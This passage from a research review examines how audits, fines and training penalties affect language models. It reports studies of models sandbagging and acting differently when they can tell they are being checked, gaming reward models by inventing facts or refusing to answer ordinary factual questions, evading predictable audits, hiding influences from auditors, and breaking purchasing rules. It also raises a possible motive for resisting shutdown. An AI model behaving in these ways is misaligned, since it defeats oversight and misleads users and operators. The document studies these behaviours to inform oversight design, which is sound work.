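Reinforcement learning alone failed with both grading methods. When the weak supervisor graded its answers, the model learned to give convincing but wrong ones. The model hardly ever tried a correct answer when graded against the ten correct answers, so training had almost nothing to reinforce.

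Imitation helped with the second problem by making correct answers common enough to reward. For example, a model that answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.8% chance of producing at least one correct answer in eight attempts. If imitation first raises its rate to 20%, the chance is 83%. The supervisor's answers did not have to be very good, because they only had to break the model's habit of answering wrongly.

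The method depended on the model being unable to tell training from ordinary use. When the researchers gave it clues to the difference, recovery with the very weak supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. A model that can tell the difference can answer correctly during training and still sandbag later. Like the emissions tests Volkswagen cheated on, a training penalty affects only the behaviour that appears while someone is checking.

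The sandbagging was also artificial, because the first team added it with narrow training. The Decoder notes that it may have been easier to remove than a habit a model developed by itself. The tasks took a single step, whereas an agent on a long project would have more places to hide poor work.

### Frequent fines and large fines

In Becker's simplest model, a 2% chance of a large fine deters as well as a 20% chance of a fine one-tenth the size. Wang, Du and colleagues tested this prediction in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), using language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. These models learned from a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people would prefer. The researchers used two larger reward models as a proxy for an answer's true quality. They called the part of a reward that true quality did not justify "rent", a term from economics.

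By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the increase in reward was rent. Its form depended on what each reward model rewarded. One gave high scores to confident detail, and models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent books, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. Another gave high scores to displays of diligence, and models trained on it left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

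Neither reward model could detect when a model agreed with a user's wrong answer, but neither gave this behaviour a higher reward, and it did not become more common. Failing to detect a behaviour therefore seems to do more harm when the training signal also rewards it.

The researchers then audited a share *p* of the answers. An audited answer received its true quality score *z*<sub>g</sub> in place of the reward model's score *z*<sub>p</sub>, minus a fine for any rent *r* above a tolerance τ. On average, an answer earned

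$$(1-p)\,z_p+p\,z_g-pF\max(0,\,r-\tau).$$

With the expected fine *pF* held constant, frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. Raising the audit probability *p* from 2% to 20% increased the model's win rate, as judged by independent AI models, by about 4 percentage points. Rare severe audits worked barely better than no audits.

Chance is one likely reason. The models produced 512 answers per training step, so a 2% rate gives about 10 audits per step and a 20% rate about 102. A model that learns from a few extreme scores receives a much less consistent signal. But the formula shows that the audit rate also changes the basic score. True quality makes up 20% of that score at the higher rate instead of 2%, which would improve training even if *F* were zero. Developers gain from frequent audits either way, but because the comparison does not isolate the effect of the fine, it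 is weaker evidence that the certainty of punishment matters more to a model than its severity.

Wang and colleagues also compared random audits with audits targeted at answers that one reward model scored much higher than another did. Per audit, the two worked equally well. Under targeted audits, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for an audit. The researchers call this a first sign that models learn to evade a rule they can anticipate. Taxpayers cluster below tax thresholds in the same way, and researchers can use economists' methods for measuring that clustering on models in training.

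The study's results are somewhat reassuring about monitors from the same model family as the agent. A reward model scored answers from its own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher, but training did not widen this gap.

### Telling a model about a fine

A threatened penalty reaches a model as information, usually in its instructions. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) told twelve models to act as a company's purchasing assistant and to consider cost and delivery times. An employee asked for printer toner. A state regulation required purchases above $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

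Complying therefore cost the company $2,400. The researchers described an audit as "unlikely" with a fine of $2,400, "possible" with a fine of $4,800, or "likely" with a fine of $7,200. On cost alone, the company should comply only if its chance of being fined is 100% for the $2,400 fine, at least 50% for the $4,800 fine, or at least a third for the $7,200 fine.

The table shows the percentage of trials in which six of the models complied.

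| Model | Required, no fine mentioned | Required, small fine | Optional, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 84% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 79% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 18% |

Mentioning a small fine lowered average compliance across the twelve models from 98% to 84%. Five of the models stayed at 100% in this comparison, although the researchers write that penalty information reduced compliance in all of them. They compare the drop with a well-known study of daycare centres, where a fine for late collection made more parents come late, apparently because they saw it as a price. But the instructions also described audits as unlikely, so weak enforcement may have mattered more than the fine itself.

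Models that broke the rule were not simply minimizing costs either. In the last column, the regulation was optional, but buying from an uncertified supplier would probably incur a $7,200 charge. An assistant that only minimized cost would have chosen the certified supplier, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 18% of trials. Its violations under the large fine do not fit Becker's condition, though its frequent violations under the small fine do, because that fine was no larger than the saving and the company would probably not have to pay it.

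The company would have paid the fine in these trials, so the experiment tests how a model handles its employer's legal risk, not whether it tries to avoid a penalty of its own. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning, which made the violation easy to see. The share of violations in which the model never mentioned the rule ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% by model, and two of the most compliant models had the highest shares. A company that wants a model to be compliant and its violations to be visible therefore has to test for both.

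### Punishment between models

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models the power to punish each other. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and could put some into a common pool, which grew by 60% and was then divided equally among all seven. A player got back about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed, so keeping all 20 left it about 15.4 tokens better off than contributing them all.

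Players could join a group that allowed punishment or one that did not. Where it was allowed, a player could spend one token to take three from another player. If the other six each spent one token to punish the same player, that player would lose 18, enough to make withholding unprofitable.

| Players | Average contribution | Free riders | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
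|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, in an earlier study | 18.3 | – | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o cooperated with hardly any punishment, so they probably did not need deterring. The reasoning model o1-mini mostly avoided the group where others could punish it and kept its tokens. The researchers conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation. Within o3-mini, more reasoning effort had mixed effects. Average contributions rose with effort, but the share of free riders was 7% at low effort, zero at medium and 30% at high.

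Punishment in a repeated game deters only players who look ahead. Teo (2026) studied this in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, using Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. People in such games typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less each round, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models did not keep more for themselves in the last round, when nobody could retaliate. They cooperated more in games with no fixed end than in games with a fixed end, so they responded to the kind of game without working out what their position in it implied.

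Teo cites a benchmark of 25 models in which cooperation collapsed in the last round of games with a known end, when defection could no longer be punished. A model that does not look ahead will miss such chances to cheat, but it will not respond to a distant penalty either. If more capable models plan further ahead, both threats and gaps in enforcement should affect them more.

### Audits that depend on what a model admits

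Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied penalties for misleading explanations. After answering a question, a model rates how much each part of the input influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. The auditor checks a rating by changing that part a few times and counting how often the answer changes. If the true influence is Δ, the rating is *q* and the auditor makes *n* changes, the average penalty per check is

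$$(q-\Delta)^2+\frac{\Delta(1-\Delta)}{n}.$$

The second term comes from chance variation and penalizes even an accurate rating. If an auditor concentrates on the parts that a model rates as important, as might be reasonable on a limited budget, a model that rates everything at 0 avoids every check, while a truthful model is still penalized for the auditor's measurement errors.

Suppose two parts each have an influence of 0.5, the auditor can check one of them, and each check uses *n* = 3 changes. A truthful model loses 0.083 on average. A model that rates both parts at 0 loses nothing if checks depend entirely on ratings, and 0.333 if they are random. If the auditor makes a random check with probability α and otherwise follows the ratings, the truthful model loses less when 0.333α > 0.083, or when α is above 25%. With 30 changes per check, α only needs to be slightly above 3%, because the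 truthful model loses less to chance. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend reserving part of the budget for checks that do not depend on the model's report.

They also considered a bonus for each reported factor that the auditor checks. This made silence less attractive, but it encouraged models to claim influence for parts that had none.

In a test using questions from four benchmarks, researchers told five commercial models the payoffs and let each model choose how to report influences. The models switched almost completely between hiding influences and reporting them truthfully as the audit rule changed.

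### Stated and inferred payoffs

Models appear to respond most consistently when they are told what each choice earns. In the explanation task, they only had to compare payoffs to pick the better-paid report, and they did so nearly every time. In the purchasing task, they were given the prices and the fine, but the probability was described only in words such as "unlikely". Some models followed the cost comparison and others did not. Teo's models were given the rules and the number of rounds but had to infer that cheating in the last round was safe, and they did not act on it.

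These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the studies differ in models, tasks and instructions. A direct test would give the same models the same task twice, once with the payoffs stated and once with payoffs they could learn only from experience. A model that chooses the option with the higher payoff when the question states the payoffs may also be showing little more than competence at a familiar kind of problem.

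If the difference is real, an operator who wants to deter a model should tell it the audit rate and the consequences in plain numbers. The purchasing experiment suggests that the expected penalty should also be large enough, since the numbers can otherwise make breaking the rule look worth the penalty. Training doesn't require such an announcement, because the reasoning model in OpenAI's experiment learned which behaviour the monitor penalised from the rewards alone.

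### Which models the evidence covers

Only the Astra results concern one of the most capable models of late 2026. They describe a change in monitorability but don't show that a penalty caused it. The experiment that established the effect of a penalty used a model that was at the frontier in early 2025.

| Finding | Models studied |
|---|---|
| Penalising reasoning hides intent | An OpenAI reasoning model of the o1 and o3-mini class |
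| Reasoning has become harder to monitor | GPT-6 Astra |
| Training an auditor too reduces wrong answers | Qwen2.5-7B |
| A weak supervisor can recover withheld performance | gpt-oss-120b |
| Frequent mild audits beat rare severe ones | Small Qwen and Llama models, 1 to 1.7 billion parameters |
| A small stated fine can lower compliance | Twelve models, ten with 24 billion to a trillion parameters and two of undisclosed size |
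| Some reasoning models free-ride despite punishment | o1 and o3-mini series |
| Models ignore the last round of a game | Qwen 2.5, up to 32 billion parameters |
| Reports follow a stated audit rule | Five commercial models |

The most encouraging training results come from small or medium-sized models, and two of them come from models that a university group can train itself. Larger models might find disguises that small ones never try, which would make penalties less effective. They might also generalise better from a few good examples, as gpt-oss-120b did from ten.

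The experiments on stated penalties included larger models, but the penalties consisted of a company's money, tokens or points. No experiment threatened a model with shutdown or loss of access. A model that cared about avoiding either would have a reason to comply and a reason to interfere with the people who decide whether to impose it.
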